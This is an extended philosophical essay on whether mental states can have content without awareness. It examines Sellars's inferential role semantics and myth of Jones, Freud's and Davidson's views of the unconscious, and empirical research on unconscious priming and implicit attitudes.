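Sellars liked to compare words with chess pieces. If a bishop goes missing, the players can use a bottle top, and the bottle top is a bishop because of how they may move it, whatever it looks like. In the same way, something can be an •it is raining• whatever it sounds like. It might even make no sound, which later allows him to extend the classification from sentences to thoughts.

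### Three kinds of move

Sellars described the role of a word or sentence in terms of three kinds of move: from perception into language, from one sentence to another, and from language into action. The sentence "It is raining" is used in all three.

A woman looks out of the window, sees drops hitting the pavement and says "It's raining". Sellars called this a language-entry transition. From "It's raining" she can infer that the street will be wet, and she can't consistently add that no water is falling from the sky. She could also have inferred "It's raining" from another sentence, such as "Everyone is coming in with a wet umbrella". Because she wants to stay dry, she says "I'll take my umbrella" and takes it. The step from stating this intention to acting on it is the exit from language. "It's raining" contributes to it by giving her a reason for the intention.

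Germans make the corresponding moves with "Es regnet", so "Es regnet" is an •it is raining•. A parrot that squawks "It's raining" whenever drops hit the window makes only the first move. It draws no conclusion about the street and does nothing about an umbrella, so on this account its squawk, however reliable, does not mean that it is raining.

Many logicians would call the inference from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet" incomplete, and would add a premise such as "Whenever it rains, the street gets wet". Some inferences are good because of their form alone. "It is raining and it is cold, so it is raining" remains a good inference whatever sentences replace "it is raining" and "it is cold". The inference about the street does not hold by form alone, since replacing "it is raining" with "it is Tuesday" makes it a bad inference.

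Sellars held that the inference "It is raining, so the street will be wet" is good as it stands. He called it a material inference, meaning that it depends on what the sentences are about as well as on their form. Another is "This is red, so it is coloured." Someone who accepts the inference about the street will also accept that if it were raining now, the street would be wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sellars thought that the material inferences an expression appears in, and especially the "would" statements they support, determine its core meaning.

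This is plausible for rain and wetness. If someone said "It's raining" at all the right moments but saw no reason to expect anything to get wet, we would doubt that he meant what we mean by it. It is less plausible for rain and cricket, since a person can understand "It's raining" without knowing that umpires stop play when it rains.

Speakers can also make these moves wrongly. If the woman mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler for rain, she says "It's raining" when she should not. Dretske's notion of information does not allow for error, but Sellars's account does, because it defines a sentence's job by the moves that speakers ought to make with it, and speakers do not always make those moves.

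### Rules that speakers do not know

Sellars argued that even if speakers ought to use words in certain ways, they cannot have learned to speak by first learning the rules. Tripodi sets out the reasoning in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*. Suppose a child had to learn the rule for "orange" before she could use the word. If someone explained the rule to her, she would need to understand the explanation, whose words have rules of their own. If she grasped the rule silently, she would need to be able to think about rules. But Sellars regarded thinking as another activity with rules, so she would have to learn those first.

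A speaker might have only a habit that happens to fit the rule. Sellars found this account too weak, because it would make her correct speech an accident. He proposed that she shows pattern-governed behaviour, which lies between such a habit and knowingly following the rule. For example, a small child says "orange" in front of an orange object and an adult applauds. After enough of this, the child says "orange" when she sees orange things and seldom otherwise. Only the adult knows the rule, but the child's behaviour doesn't fit it by accident, because the adult used the rule to shape that behaviour.

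On this account, people can speak meaningfully without having considered, let alone accepted, the rules that give their words meaning. That seems right, since few English speakers could say when to use "the" and when to use "a", though they rarely get it wrong.

The account of learning is weaker. Sellars borrowed it from the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained learning by reward. Tripodi cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who pointed out in 2000 that reward and imitation cannot explain how children of fourteen months learn even simple words, because they already need a range of conceptual and social abilities to do so. Gauker (2025) objects more generally that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are. Examples such as the umbrella make the idea clear enough to use, but they give no way to decide which moves are correct in a disputed case.

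### The myth of Jones

Sellars still had to extend his account from sentences to thoughts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains why this was difficult. A child can learn what a cow is because somebody can point one out to her, but nobody can point out a thought. According to Sellars, she cannot get the concept of a thought by noticing her own thoughts either, because she must already have the concept to notice something as a thought. He rejected what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that having an experience or a thought is enough to know what it is.

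He replaced it with a myth of his own, which begins with people who talk and act as we do but have no words for anything inner. He called them Ryleans, after the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that talk about the mind is largely talk about how people behave or tend to behave. The Ryleans can describe the world around them, say what words mean, and explain what they see by supposing there are things they cannot see. If someone asked them what thinking is, they would describe it as talking sensibly, or being ready to.

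In Sellars's story, Jones watches a woman change a kitchen tap. At first she reads the instructions aloud and announces what she will do next. Then she falls silent but carries on just as intelligently. Jones proposes that something continues inside her when she stops talking, and that the same sort of thing causes her to talk when she does. He calls these inner episodes thoughts.

In Sellars's myth, Jones describes inner states by modelling them on speech. Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, gives the example of someone who says that it is raining. To explain the remark, Jones supposes that an inner state caused it, and he describes this state as a state that it is raining. The state has the same content as the remark and is also an assertion, but it has no volume or accent. Other inner states correspond to wishes. They can cause people both to say what they want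 and to go and get it, which is why people can usually say what they are doing.

Jones then teaches his theory to the others. When Tom sees Dick glance at the window and pick up an umbrella, he says "Dick is thinking that it's raining". Dick can look at the umbrella in his own hand and draw the same conclusion about himself, like the man who said "I suppose I must resent him" after his wife listed the evidence.

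In the last stage, Jones trains Dick to report his own thoughts. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it's raining" and Dick's behaviour bears this out, and frowns when it does not. Dick gradually learns to say what he is thinking, usually correctly, without first observing his own behaviour. The Ryleans then begin to talk about the special access each person has to his own thoughts. Sellars agreed that we have such access, but he thought we acquire it by learning to use a theory.

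If the story is coherent, thoughts can have content and cause behaviour before anyone can avow them. The woman already had thoughts about the tap before Jones invented a word for them. As Tripodi puts it, the Ryleans had thoughts all along but were not aware of having them.

The story is a thought experiment, so it cannot show that anyone has thoughts like these. Rosenthal gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. When the solution to a nagging problem suddenly occurs to someone, unconscious thinking must have led up to it. He then infers that because some thoughts are unconscious, all of them might have been, which does not follow. Some banknotes are forgeries, but they could not all be, because a forgery has to imitate a real one. Someone who thinks that unconscious thoughts depend on conscious ones will likewise say that thoughts could not all be unconscious. To answer Sellars,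 that person has to say what the Ryleans lack that their inner states would need in order to be about taps and rain.

Tripodi has a different objection, about the training. Sellars said that Dick learns to respond to his own thought by saying "I am thinking that it's raining", and Sellars meant "respond" in the sense used in theories of conditioning. Tripodi argues that this assumption invalidates the myth. A conditioned response does seem too little for self-knowledge, since a smoke alarm also responds reliably to smoke. But the objection affects only the last stage of the myth. If Jones's training could not produce real self-knowledge, we would need a better account of how people come to know their thoughts, though those thoughts would still have had content before the training.

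The resentful man is a harder case than the woman with the tap, who would readily have said what she was doing if anyone had asked. His state, if he has it, makes him forget a birthday and stay at home at Christmas, but it does not lead him to say that his brother talked their father into leaving him the house. It plays only part of the role that such a belief would normally play. Jones could still ascribe the belief to him, because the theory also covers states that cause behaviour other than speech, but he would have less evidence and more rival explanations. A dream image may play even less of that role, which makes Sellars's account difficult to apply to dreams.

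### Seeing and merely seeming to see

The myth separates having a thought from being able to report it. Elsewhere in the same essay, Sellars also distinguishes a thought's content from its endorsement, using a story about John, who works in a necktie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John holds up a tie and says it is green. A friend takes him outside, where the tie is plainly blue. John is puzzled, but after a few more mistakes he learns to say "It looks green" under the lamps instead of "It's green".

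Sellars thought that when John says the tie looks green, he mentions the claim he is inclined to make but holds back from making it. John is not reporting a new kind of object, a green appearance. In section 22 Sellars compares three situations: someone sees that an object over there is red, the object looks red to her, and there merely looks to her to be a red object over there. He says that the content is the same in all three, and that they differ in how far she endorses it. He admits that the content is not strictly the same, because in the last case there may be no particular object for it to be about.

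| Situation | Does she accept that something is there? | Does she accept that it is red? |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that the object over there is red | Yes | Yes |
| The object over there looks red to her | Yes | Not on this basis |
| There merely looks to her to be a red object over there | Not on this basis | Not on this basis |

The philosophers deVries and Coates describe two aspects of perceptual knowledge in Sellars. First, the world "wrings" (Sellars's word) a content from the perceiver, whether she likes it or not. Second, because she can reflect, she can then endorse that content or withhold her endorsement to some degree.

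A straight stick half under water looks bent, even to someone who knows it is straight. Her experience represents the stick as bent, and she rejects what it represents. If the content depended on her acceptance, there would be nothing for her to reject. The example therefore counts against any theory on which a state gets its content from its owner's acceptance.

John's situation differs from the resentful man's in two ways, so it doesn't show that Sellars has made room for unconscious beliefs. John is aware of the content he does not endorse and can describe it to a customer, while the man is unaware of the content his wife ascribes to him. John also doesn't believe that the tie is green and will not sell it as green, but the man's wife thinks he does believe the content she ascribes to him, because he acts as if it were true. John's case, in section 22, shows that a content can occur without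 its owner judging it true, but Sellars needs the myth of Jones to show that a content can occur without its owner knowing about it.

Sellars also argued that nobody could understand "looks red" without first understanding "is red", because people can withhold a claim only if they know how to make one. So John's ability to withhold endorsement in a particular case does not show that a creature could have contents without ever endorsing anything. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's approach, built a theory of meaning around commitment to claims. Sellars's argument also raises a difficulty about animals, which do not make claims.

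### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm thought that Sellars had the order of explanation backwards, and the two argued about it in letters they published in 1958. Chisholm wrote that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, but that if thoughts were not about anything, nothing else would be either. If there were no people and the wind happened to scratch the letters "Hund" in some sand, the letters would not mean dog. Hospers illustrated this view with the light of the moon.

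Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that Sellars and Chisholm both denied that a purely behavioural vocabulary could replace words such as "think" and "believe". They disagreed about how to analyse statements such as "'Hund' means dog". Chisholm wanted to treat them as statements about the thoughts that German speakers use the word to express, whereas Sellars held that an analysis need not mention thoughts.

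Sellars's reply relies on a distinction that Rosenthal traces to Aristotle, between how things are in themselves and how we come to know about them. Tables consist of subatomic particles and couldn't exist without them. But people knew about tables long before particles, and they formed the idea of a particle by starting from objects they could see. Sellars held that thoughts and speech are related in the same way. Thoughts cause speech, so he could agree with Chisholm that there would be no meaningful speech without them, but he denied that we have to understand thoughts before we can understand what speech means. The Ryleans' words mean something because the Ryleans think, but the Ryleans can say what their words mean without having heard of thoughts.

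This is a good reply to Chisholm's letters, because it accepts that speech depends on thought and shows that his conclusion about analysis needs a further argument. Rosenthal reports that John Searle, who holds a version of that conclusion, allows teachers to use language to introduce the idea of a thought's content, but insists that we must define what speakers mean in terms of the content of thoughts. Rosenthal asks where we would get the concepts for such a definition. Being conscious of a thought does not by itself provide the concept of a thought, or of its being about rain. Saying that these concepts are innate, without separate evidence, does not explain where they come from.

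Bloom's work on word learning may provide some of that evidence. If children already need some grasp of other people's minds to learn their first words, then they do not get it by listening to talk and building a theory, as the Ryleans did. Tripodi thinks Sellars can accept this, since children's grasp might be tacit and would not amount to the concept of a thought as an inner episode. Bloom's work still makes the myth a poor guide to how real children develop. But Sellars offered the myth as an account of what the concept of a thought involves, and the evidence about infants is less decisive on that question.

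Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, later proposed settling the matter by trying both orders of explanation and seeing which gives the simpler set of concepts. In his own attempt, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He leaves attributing, considering and endeavouring undefined and uses them to define reference and belief. For instance, to believe that you are wise, I attribute to myself the property of standing in a certain relation to just one person, who is wise.

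Chisholm's account uses only three undefined notions, but all three already involve aboutness, so he explains the content of language by assuming that thoughts have content. Sellars tries to explain both, but he assumes that there are correct and incorrect ways to use words. Chisholm could ask what makes a use correct. If it is correct for the child to say "orange" because the adult thinks that the fruit is orange, then the explanation again relies on a thought with content. Sellars can answer that the adult learned her standards from other speakers, but the same question then arises about those speakers.

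The dispute therefore remains partly open. It has limited bearing on unconscious states, because Chisholm claims that words depend on thoughts, and those thoughts need not be conscious. To rule out unconscious content, he would also have to show that only conscious thoughts are about things in their own right, which the argument in his letters does not establish.

### The holism objection

Another objection is that if every inference contributes to content, people who draw different inferences from a sentence mean different things by it. Ana, a meteorologist, can infer from "It's raining" that a cold front has arrived, but her four-year-old son Leo cannot. They would therefore mean different things by the sentence, and if she said that it was raining and he said that it was not, they would not contradict each other. A person could hardly change her mind either, since each new belief would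 alter the inferences she makes and therefore the content of her other beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made objections of this kind prominent in *Holism* (1992).

One remedy is to count only some of the inferences, such as the one from rain to wetness, and leave out those about cold fronts and cricket. This requires a principled way to separate what belongs to a word's meaning from what people generally believe about the thing, and W. V. Quine had argued that there is none. Many who reject Quine's conclusion still find the two hard to separate.

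Sellars's dot quotes suggest a different answer. A word is a •red• if it functions in a relevantly similar way to "red", so two words can be •red•s without functioning in exactly the same way. How much similarity we need may depend on our purpose. Ana's and Leo's beliefs about rain are similar enough for deciding whether to bring in the washing. Fodor and Lepore reply that this only postpones the problem. To find out whether two people make similar inferences, we have to match the sentences in those inferences, which requires already knowing which sentences have the same content.

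The moves into and out of language help us compare what two people mean. Ana and Leo both say "It's raining" when they see drops falling, and both put up their hoods. We can observe this without first matching their other beliefs, and then go on from sentences about rain to sentences about weather in general. This works less well for sentences such as "Inflation erodes savings", which are less directly connected to anything people can see or do.

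Sellars's better reply is that a sentence's job depends on the moves the rules of the language allow, not on the moves a particular speaker makes. In chess, a bishop is the same piece for a grandmaster and a beginner, although the grandmaster sees far more that she can do with it. Ana and Leo speak the same language, so the same rules apply to both, which is why he can be wrong about whether it is raining and she can correct him. This explains how people who know different amounts can disagree. But it does not tell us which inferences belong to the rules, so Quine's problem remains for the language as a whole, though no longer for each speaker.

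Rosenthal attributes resistance to holism to a view he rejects, that consciousness by itself reveals what a thought is. This may explain why holism seems strange to many people, since the thought that it is raining does not feel as if it depends on hundreds of others. But whatever thoughts feel like, the difficulty about Ana and Leo would arise even for someone who studied speakers only from the outside, so Sellars also needs the reply about rules.

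### Words and the world

Critics also ask how inferences could connect a word with the world. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could trace characters to other characters for years and never find out which one means rain. This objection, in its simple form, does not apply to Sellars's account, because he includes in a sentence's role its connections to perception and action as well as its inferential connections to other sentences. The student with the dictionary has only the connections between sentences.

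Hilary Putnam described a harder case in 1975. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have made the same inferences with "It's raining", yet one would have been talking about water and the other about something else. A defender of Sellars can reply that their moves into language differed, because different liquids set them off. The job of a sentence then depends on both what happens inside the speaker and what is falling from the sky.

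Sellars refused to treat reference as a basic relation between words and things. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his view with two German expressions for Venice. "Venedig" is the city's name, so it is a •Venice•. "Die Königin der Adria", which means "the Queen of the Adriatic", also refers to Venice, but it is not a •Venice• because it is a description and has a different job. For Sellars, to say that it refers to Venice is to say that it has some job that is equivalent, as far as truth is concerned, to the job of a •Venice•. We can therefore swap the two expressions in an ordinary statement about the city without changing whether the statement is true. The swap fails in reports of what people believe, as it did with Eisenhower. This analysis relies on the notion of truth, which Sellars defined as correct assertibility. A statement is true if the rules of the language, together with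 whatever other information they call for, make it correct to assert. Someone who wanted to know how words connect with things may feel that Sellars has told them only about words.

Sellars tried to answer this worry with the idea of picturing. A walker might say what she passes: "A gate. Now a stream. Now an oak on the left." Her remarks are also events in the world, and their order and features correspond to the arrangement of the things around her, much as marks on a map correspond to a landscape. Sellars thought any language able to describe the world must include simple factual statements that correspond to their surroundings in this way. He regarded this correspondence as a natural relation between objects, which could be more or less accurate, and thought one task of science was to improve it.

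The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that picturing has puzzled many readers and that Millikan's work echoes the idea. Picturing supplies a connection with the world that does not consist of more words. But it could not replace the rules, because a correspondence alone is not a claim that anyone could get wrong. For example, a tree's rings correspond closely to the years it has lived, but they are not about those years.

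## Can states that ignore logic have inferential roles?

Freud and Sellars both explained the meaning of a mental state by its connections. Freud looked for the thought that links a dream to the rest of the dreamer's mental life. Sellars held that a thought is about rain because drops on the window prompt it, other thoughts follow from it, and it leads people to pick up umbrellas. On both accounts, a person can be in a mental state without knowing what it means. Both also thought that meaning depends on a larger whole. Freud warned that his examples of the dream-work are persuasive only within the interpretation of an entire dream, and Sellars thought that a word has a function only in relation to other words.

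But most of the connections that interested Freud are causes, whereas Sellars's are moves that a speaker ought to make. Freud said that nobody can think of a number at random, because background thoughts determine the number. Suppose a woman says "seventeen" because she grew up at number 17. Her memory of the house explains her answer but doesn't give her a reason for it, and she would have made no mistake if she had said "forty".

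In 1915 Freud made the difference much sharper. The psychoanalytic encyclopedia *No Subject* quotes his claim that the core of the unconscious consists of wishful impulses that are "exempt from mutual contradiction". He said that this system contains no negation, doubt or degrees of certainty, and that two incompatible wishes merge into a compromise instead of cancelling out. The article *Unconscious, The* adds that, for Freud, unconscious processes have no reference to time. He had already written in 1900 that the dream-work does not think, calculate or judge, and only gives its material a new form.

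On Sellars's account, "It's raining" has its content partly because it excludes "It's not raining". If a system could hold both and drew no conclusions from either, the two would have the same inferential role.

Some of this difficulty disappears if the impulses really are wishes. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1982) considers someone who has made two promises that require her to be in Addis Ababa and Bora Bora at the same time. She can want to keep both without contradicting herself. A wish can also exclude outcomes without containing a "not". Thirst is a wish for a drink only if some outcomes, such as eating a biscuit, would leave it unsatisfied. But Freud read the dream of the three bad theatre tickets as containing the thought "It was absurd to marry so early", and it is harder to see how a system without negation, doubt or time could contain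 that thought.

### Latent thoughts with ordinary logic

Freud could reply that this thought never belonged to the dream-work. He regarded the latent thoughts as complicated intellectual products formed during the day. The dream-work then alters them much as a dirty photocopier alters a letter. The photocopier drops some words and adds smudges without understanding the letter, whose content comes from the person who wrote it.

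Freud opens the last chapter of *The Interpretation of Dreams* with a dream in which the sleeper reasons well. After his sick child died, a father went to sleep in the next room with the door open, while an old man kept watch by the body, which was surrounded by candles. The father dreamt that the child stood by his bed, caught his arm and whispered, "Father, don't you see I'm burning?" He woke, saw a bright glare, and hurried in to find that the old man had fallen asleep and a fallen candle had burnt one of the child's arms.

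Freud accepted the simple explanation that the glare had reached the sleeping father's eyes, and that he concluded, as he would have done awake, that a candle had fallen over. The father may also have gone to sleep worrying that the old watchman was not up to the task. The thought that something was burning had much of the role that Sellars describes, because light prompted it and it followed from what the father knew about the candles and the watchman.

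The dream also showed the child alive, and Freud thought the father kept sleeping for a moment because he wished to see this. The image of the living child had hardly any rational connections. The father's knowledge that his child was dead did not prevent it, and he did not conclude from it that no funeral was needed. So one short dream can contain both a state that works like a belief and one that does not.

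We can ask the same questions about the theatre dream, taking the latent thought to be that it was absurd to marry so early.

| Connection | What we would expect | What Freud's case contains |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the thought | News of a woman her age who waited | Her husband had just told her about Elise's engagement |
| What supports it | "I could have waited too" | Freud supplies this step, and she accepts it afterwards |
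| What follows from it | "I could have found someone better" | The sums of money fit, if Freud is right about what they stand for |
| What it rules out | "I married at the right time" | No sign that she had given this up |
| What she does about it | She advises a younger friend to wait, say | No such behaviour |

The case gives fairly good evidence of what caused the thought but poor evidence of its effects. The effects matter because a cause can bring a topic to mind without producing a judgment about it. News of the engagement might have made the woman wonder whether she had married too early, or fear that she had, and either could have shaped the dream. To ascribe the belief that she had married too early, Freud would need to know how she treated her husband over the following months, or whether she reacted to other late engagements.

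The mapping fails altogether for the image itself. If a couple buy three tickets, it follows that one seat will be empty, but nothing follows about marriage. Freud also held that an element in a dream can stand for its opposite, so the same three tickets could in principle have meant that she had been wise to marry young, and the image does not rule out either meaning. It may still be evidence of the thought, as a blush can be evidence of embarrassment, but it does not have the inferential role of a judgment about her marriage.

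The best account of this dream locates the content in the latent thoughts, but it covers only part of Freud's theory. The woman's regret could be merely latent, and so otherwise like a conscious thought. But Freud thought that repressed childhood wishes supplied much of the force behind dreams, and these are the states he described as exempt from contradiction.

### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson thought a mental state is the state it is because of its "location in a logical space". We cannot sensibly say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless he has many true beliefs about ice, for example that it is cold and turns into water. Someone can be wrong and inconsistent about a good deal, but if we ascribe too much confusion to him, we lose our grounds for ascribing any particular thought to him.

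Davidson's problem was that people are nevertheless irrational. He imagines a young man who believes he has a well-turned calf because he wants to have one. The belief pleases him, so he has a reason to want to hold it, but his wish is not evidence that it is true. His desire is a mental cause of the belief without being a reason for it. This is hard to describe, because the belief looks rational if we treat the desire as a good reason for it, and it no longer looks irrational if we treat the desire as a blind force, like a blow to the head, since a blow to the head is not the kind of thing that could support a belief.

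Davidson's example of a mental cause that is not a reason involves two people. Someone grows a beautiful flower because she wants a neighbour to come into her garden. The neighbour sees it and comes in for a closer look. The gardener's desire caused the visit, but it was not the neighbour's reason for coming, and the neighbour may not have known about it. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen inside one person. The mind has parts, each with a fairly consistent set of beliefs and desires, and a state in one part can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. He did not think of the parts as little people, and he allowed them to overlap, so the same belief could belong to more than one.

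This picture fits the man who resents his brother. One set of attitudes includes the belief about the house, the anger, and the view that Christmas at his brother's would be unbearable. Another includes his affection for his brother and his conviction that he bears no grudge. Each set makes sense on its own, and the belief about the house has an almost normal role in the resentful set. The contradiction arises only when we put the two sets together. Davidson added that unconscious states create no special problem for this picture, because a person can knowingly act against his own better judgment.

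Several philosophers have denied that we need to divide the mind to explain irrationality. Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, offers a simpler reading of the garden example. The gardener's desire affects the neighbour indirectly, through the flower. Within one person, a desire to do something foolish could likewise work indirectly, by making her ignore the principle that she should do what she judges best. This explanation adds a step to the causal chain but doesn't require a separate part of the mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against a related objection from John Heil, who thinks that a desire can simply be stronger than the importance its owner gives it. Davidson noted that humming a tune can help someone remember a name, a harmless case of a mental cause that is not a reason.

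Masako Ota (2005) argues that the partition also seems inconsistent with Davidson's holism. Davidson accepted that dividing the mind goes against the principle that we should interpret people as consistent, but said that it was a matter of degree. His reply seems adequate for explaining content, if not for fully explaining irrationality. The man's belief needs enough related attitudes to count as being about the house, and it can have those even if it conflicts with other things he thinks.

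Brakel (2002) raises a more damaging objection in *Phantasy and Wish*. Freud never described the unconscious as a coherent system of beliefs and desires, so Davidson saves the content of unconscious states by making them more rational than Freud said they were. His account works for a grudge held for reasons, but it does not apply to states that lack negation and have no sense of time.

### Content from wishes and imagination

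Jim Hopkins's account of wishful dreaming starts with something simpler than a system of beliefs, a dream of drinking caused directly by thirst. In *Patterns of Interpretation* he calls such dream experiences "b-representations", because they resemble beliefs or perceptions but are not formed in response to the facts.

The imagined scene has a small role, since a wish produces it and it calms the wish. We can identify its content by what would satisfy the wish, so it represents drinking and not eating. The scene can also be wrong. Hopkins points out that the dreamer still needs a drink and is only dreaming, so he misrepresents both his situation and his activity. This account doesn't require the dreamer to draw conclusions or notice contradictions. Gardner likewise rejects the picture of the unconscious as a second mind. He regards it as a source of inherently irrational desires expressed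 in wish-fulfilment and phantasy (a spelling psychoanalysts often use for unconscious imagining).

Brakel asks what could fix the content of such states if rationality does not. She uses Freud's term "primary process" for mental activity that has no past or future, does not check itself against reality, has no stable point of view, or tolerates contradictions. She argues that tolerance of contradiction can follow from the other features. For example, if every moment is an isolated "now", a scene in which a door is shut does not contradict an earlier one in which it is open.

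Brakel's answer draws on Millikan's appeal to biological function. A toad will snap at lead pellets as readily as at bugs, but a small, fast-moving image on its retina represents a bug, because toads benefited from the reflex only when a bug was there. The toad's state has content even though the toad does not reason. Brakel extends this account to phantasy using the example of play. When a puppy play-fights with a littermate, no real fight is going on, but the practice may help in a real fight later. On her view, phantasies of fighting helped animals survive when there was no fight at the time, there was one later, and the phantasy had provided useful practice for it. These conditions fix the phantasy's content, much as the presence of real bugs fixes the content of the toad's state.

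Play is good evidence that animals can benefit from acting out what is not the case, but weaker evidence about the exact content of a phantasy, since the same rough-and-tumble might prepare a puppy for fighting, hunting or mating. Brakel also concedes that she has not explained the phantasies that most interested Freud, such as Oedipal ones, and suggests that some of them might serve creative thought instead. A judgment about having married too early is particularly difficult for her to explain, because it concerns the past, which the dreamer can no longer prepare for. If primary processes have no past tense, the thought "It was absurd to marry so early" cannot be a product of them.

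According to the blog post *on the intentionality of wish-fulfilling thought and behaviour* (2015), Tamas Pataki thinks accounts of this kind are often superfluous, because ordinary explanations by belief and desire often cover wish-fulfilment, provided we understand those explanations deeply enough. He may be right about a commuter who imagines his holiday on a crowded train because he wants to feel better and believes that daydreaming will help. But the thirsty sleeper's wish can produce a dream of water without any plan to dream of it or any belief about what dreaming would achieve.

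A wish with this limited content can be about drinking, or about a dead child being alive, but it is not enough for a regret about one's choice of husband, which requires an idea of the past and of what might have happened. Both kinds of state might contribute to the same dream, and Freud combined them, but evidence for one does not support the other.

### Numbers that people cannot see

Laboratory studies can at least show how much people do with meanings outside awareness. In *Imaging Unconscious Semantic Priming*, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (1998) had people press one key if a number was larger than five and another if it was smaller. Before each number, the researchers flashed another number, the prime, for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters. People could not reliably tell whether a prime had appeared, but they responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the prime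 was on the same side of five as the number they were judging. The effect also occurred when one number was a word and the other a digit, such as "nine" before 6, which suggests that it did not depend on the shape of the symbol.

Another possible explanation was that people had learned to associate the sight of "9" with the right-hand key, since the same numbers served as both primes and visible targets. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald (2000) found that people who had repeatedly classified "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant responded to a hidden "smile" as if it were unpleasant too, apparently because they were reacting to the pieces it shared with those words rather than to the meaning of "smile".

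Greenwald, Abrams, Naccache and Dehaene (2003) found evidence for both explanations in one set of experiments. People judged whether two-digit numbers were larger or smaller than 55. Hidden numbers that had never appeared as targets still influenced their answers, so learned links between a symbol and a key cannot explain everything. But after people had practised classifying 73 as larger, a hidden 37 also pushed them towards "larger", because they had picked up the digits without combining them into the right number.

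In a 2009 meta-analysis of hidden priming, Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.80 standard deviations when people sorted targets into categories, and 0.47 when they read the targets aloud or decided whether they were real words. They concluded that hidden primes can affect people through their meaning, and that effects are larger when people can also form links between stimuli and responses.

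Whether the primes were unconscious is less certain. Researchers usually check by asking people to guess the prime on each trial, then compare these near-chance guesses with an average difference in reaction time over many trials. The comparison is unfair because averaging can make a very weak signal look reliable. Sascha Meyen and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 15 influential studies with a better comparison and found that many did not support the claim that indirect measures such as reaction time had picked up more than people could report. The priming effects are real, but some may depend on faint awareness.

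### Reading and arithmetic without awareness

Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012) made a much stronger claim in *Reading and Doing Arithmetic Nonconsciously*. They showed text to one eye and rapidly changing coloured patterns to the other, which can keep the text out of awareness for seconds. Odd phrases such as "I ironed coffee" reached awareness sooner than sensible ones such as "I ironed clothes". In other experiments, they showed people hidden sums such as "9 − 3 − 4" and then had them read a visible number aloud. People were faster when the number was the answer to a hidden subtraction, but not when it was the answer to a hidden addition. If people can do this, they can combine several meanings according to rules without being aware of any of them.

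Hugh Rabagliati, Alexander Robertson and David Carmel (2018) tried to reproduce the language results in ten studies with samples large enough to detect the effect. They found no evidence that people understood hidden words or phrases. Simpler features, such as the length of a sentence and whether the alphabet was familiar, made a difference, so the method could detect some unconscious processing.

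The arithmetic result has held up little better. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the original data and found only weak evidence for priming, and no evidence that subtraction differed from addition. David Shanks (2017) identified a problem with excluding participants who score above chance on the awareness test. The remaining group, which looks unaware, can still include people who saw part of the sum but scored badly by luck.

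Liad Mudrik and Leon Deouell (2022) reached a similar overall conclusion in their review of brain studies. They found initial support for unconscious processing of words, possibly including their meaning, but no robust evidence that people unconsciously integrate whole sentences. In *Studying Unconscious Processing*, Stockart and colleagues (2025) sought agreement among researchers on how to study such effects.

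Anna-Marie Armstrong and Zoltan Dienes (2013) ran a series of experiments that bear directly on Freud's claim about negation. They flashed a hidden instruction to pick or not to pick a noun, then asked people to choose between two nouns. People chose correctly more often than chance, even when the instruction contained a "not". The researchers set the level of visibility by what people said they could see, and someone with a faint impression may say that she is only guessing. The result still gives some reason to doubt that all unconscious processing lacks negation, but it does not refute Freud, because a two-word instruction is very different from a repressed wish.

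### Are implicit attitudes associations or beliefs?

Implicit preferences last longer and offer a closer comparison with the resentful man. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort pictures and words with two keys. If someone is faster when pleasant words share a key with one social group than with another, psychologists infer an implicit preference for that group. The person may sincerely deny having it. Psychologists long thought of such preferences as associations, like the link between salt and pepper. An association brings one idea to mind after another, but it is not a claim, so it cannot contradict what the person believes.

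The philosopher Tamar Gendler called a related kind of state "alief". For example, someone on a glass walkway over a canyon may tremble while firmly believing that it is safe. Brakel thinks aliefs are very similar to what she calls neurotic beliefs, but adds that people often mistake neurotic beliefs for real beliefs and act on them. Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that implicit attitudes are closer to belief than this suggests, because they respond to reasoning and evidence in ways that associations should not.

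In a study by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015), people read about a man who had broken into his neighbours' houses and removed precious things, and they formed a bad implicit impression of him. When they then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children, they reinterpreted his actions and their implicit impressions turned positive. By contrast, Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) found that people quickly formed implicit preferences between invented groups, but barely changed them after being asked to suppose that the groups had swapped characters.

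Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) tested inference more directly with 3,928 participants, who read statements such as "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere" and then saw either a blue square or something else. When the square appeared, their implicit evaluations reflected the conclusion that Ibbonif was sincere. When it did not, some participants wrongly concluded that he was insincere, and implicit evaluations also reflected this mistake. An association between "Ibbonif" and "sincere" would not by itself explain these differences, since the two words appeared together in both cases.

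Kurdi, Morehouse and Dunham (2023) combined 660 results from more than 23,000 people in a meta-analysis. They compared how people's evaluations were affected by the way things are related, such as one medicine causing an illness and another preventing it, and by merely seeing the things together. When the two conflicted, the relation had the larger influence on average, by 0.97 standard deviations on the evaluations people reported and 0.27 on implicit measures. The implicit results varied so much that in some settings mere pairing could be expected to have the larger influence.

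These experiments show that reasoning can change implicit attitudes, but people read the statements consciously and may have drawn the conclusions consciously too. If so, the implicit measure could reflect the result of the reasoning even if the implicit state played no part in it. It is also unclear whether the attitudes are unconscious. When Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own test results for several social groups, the predictions were surprisingly accurate.

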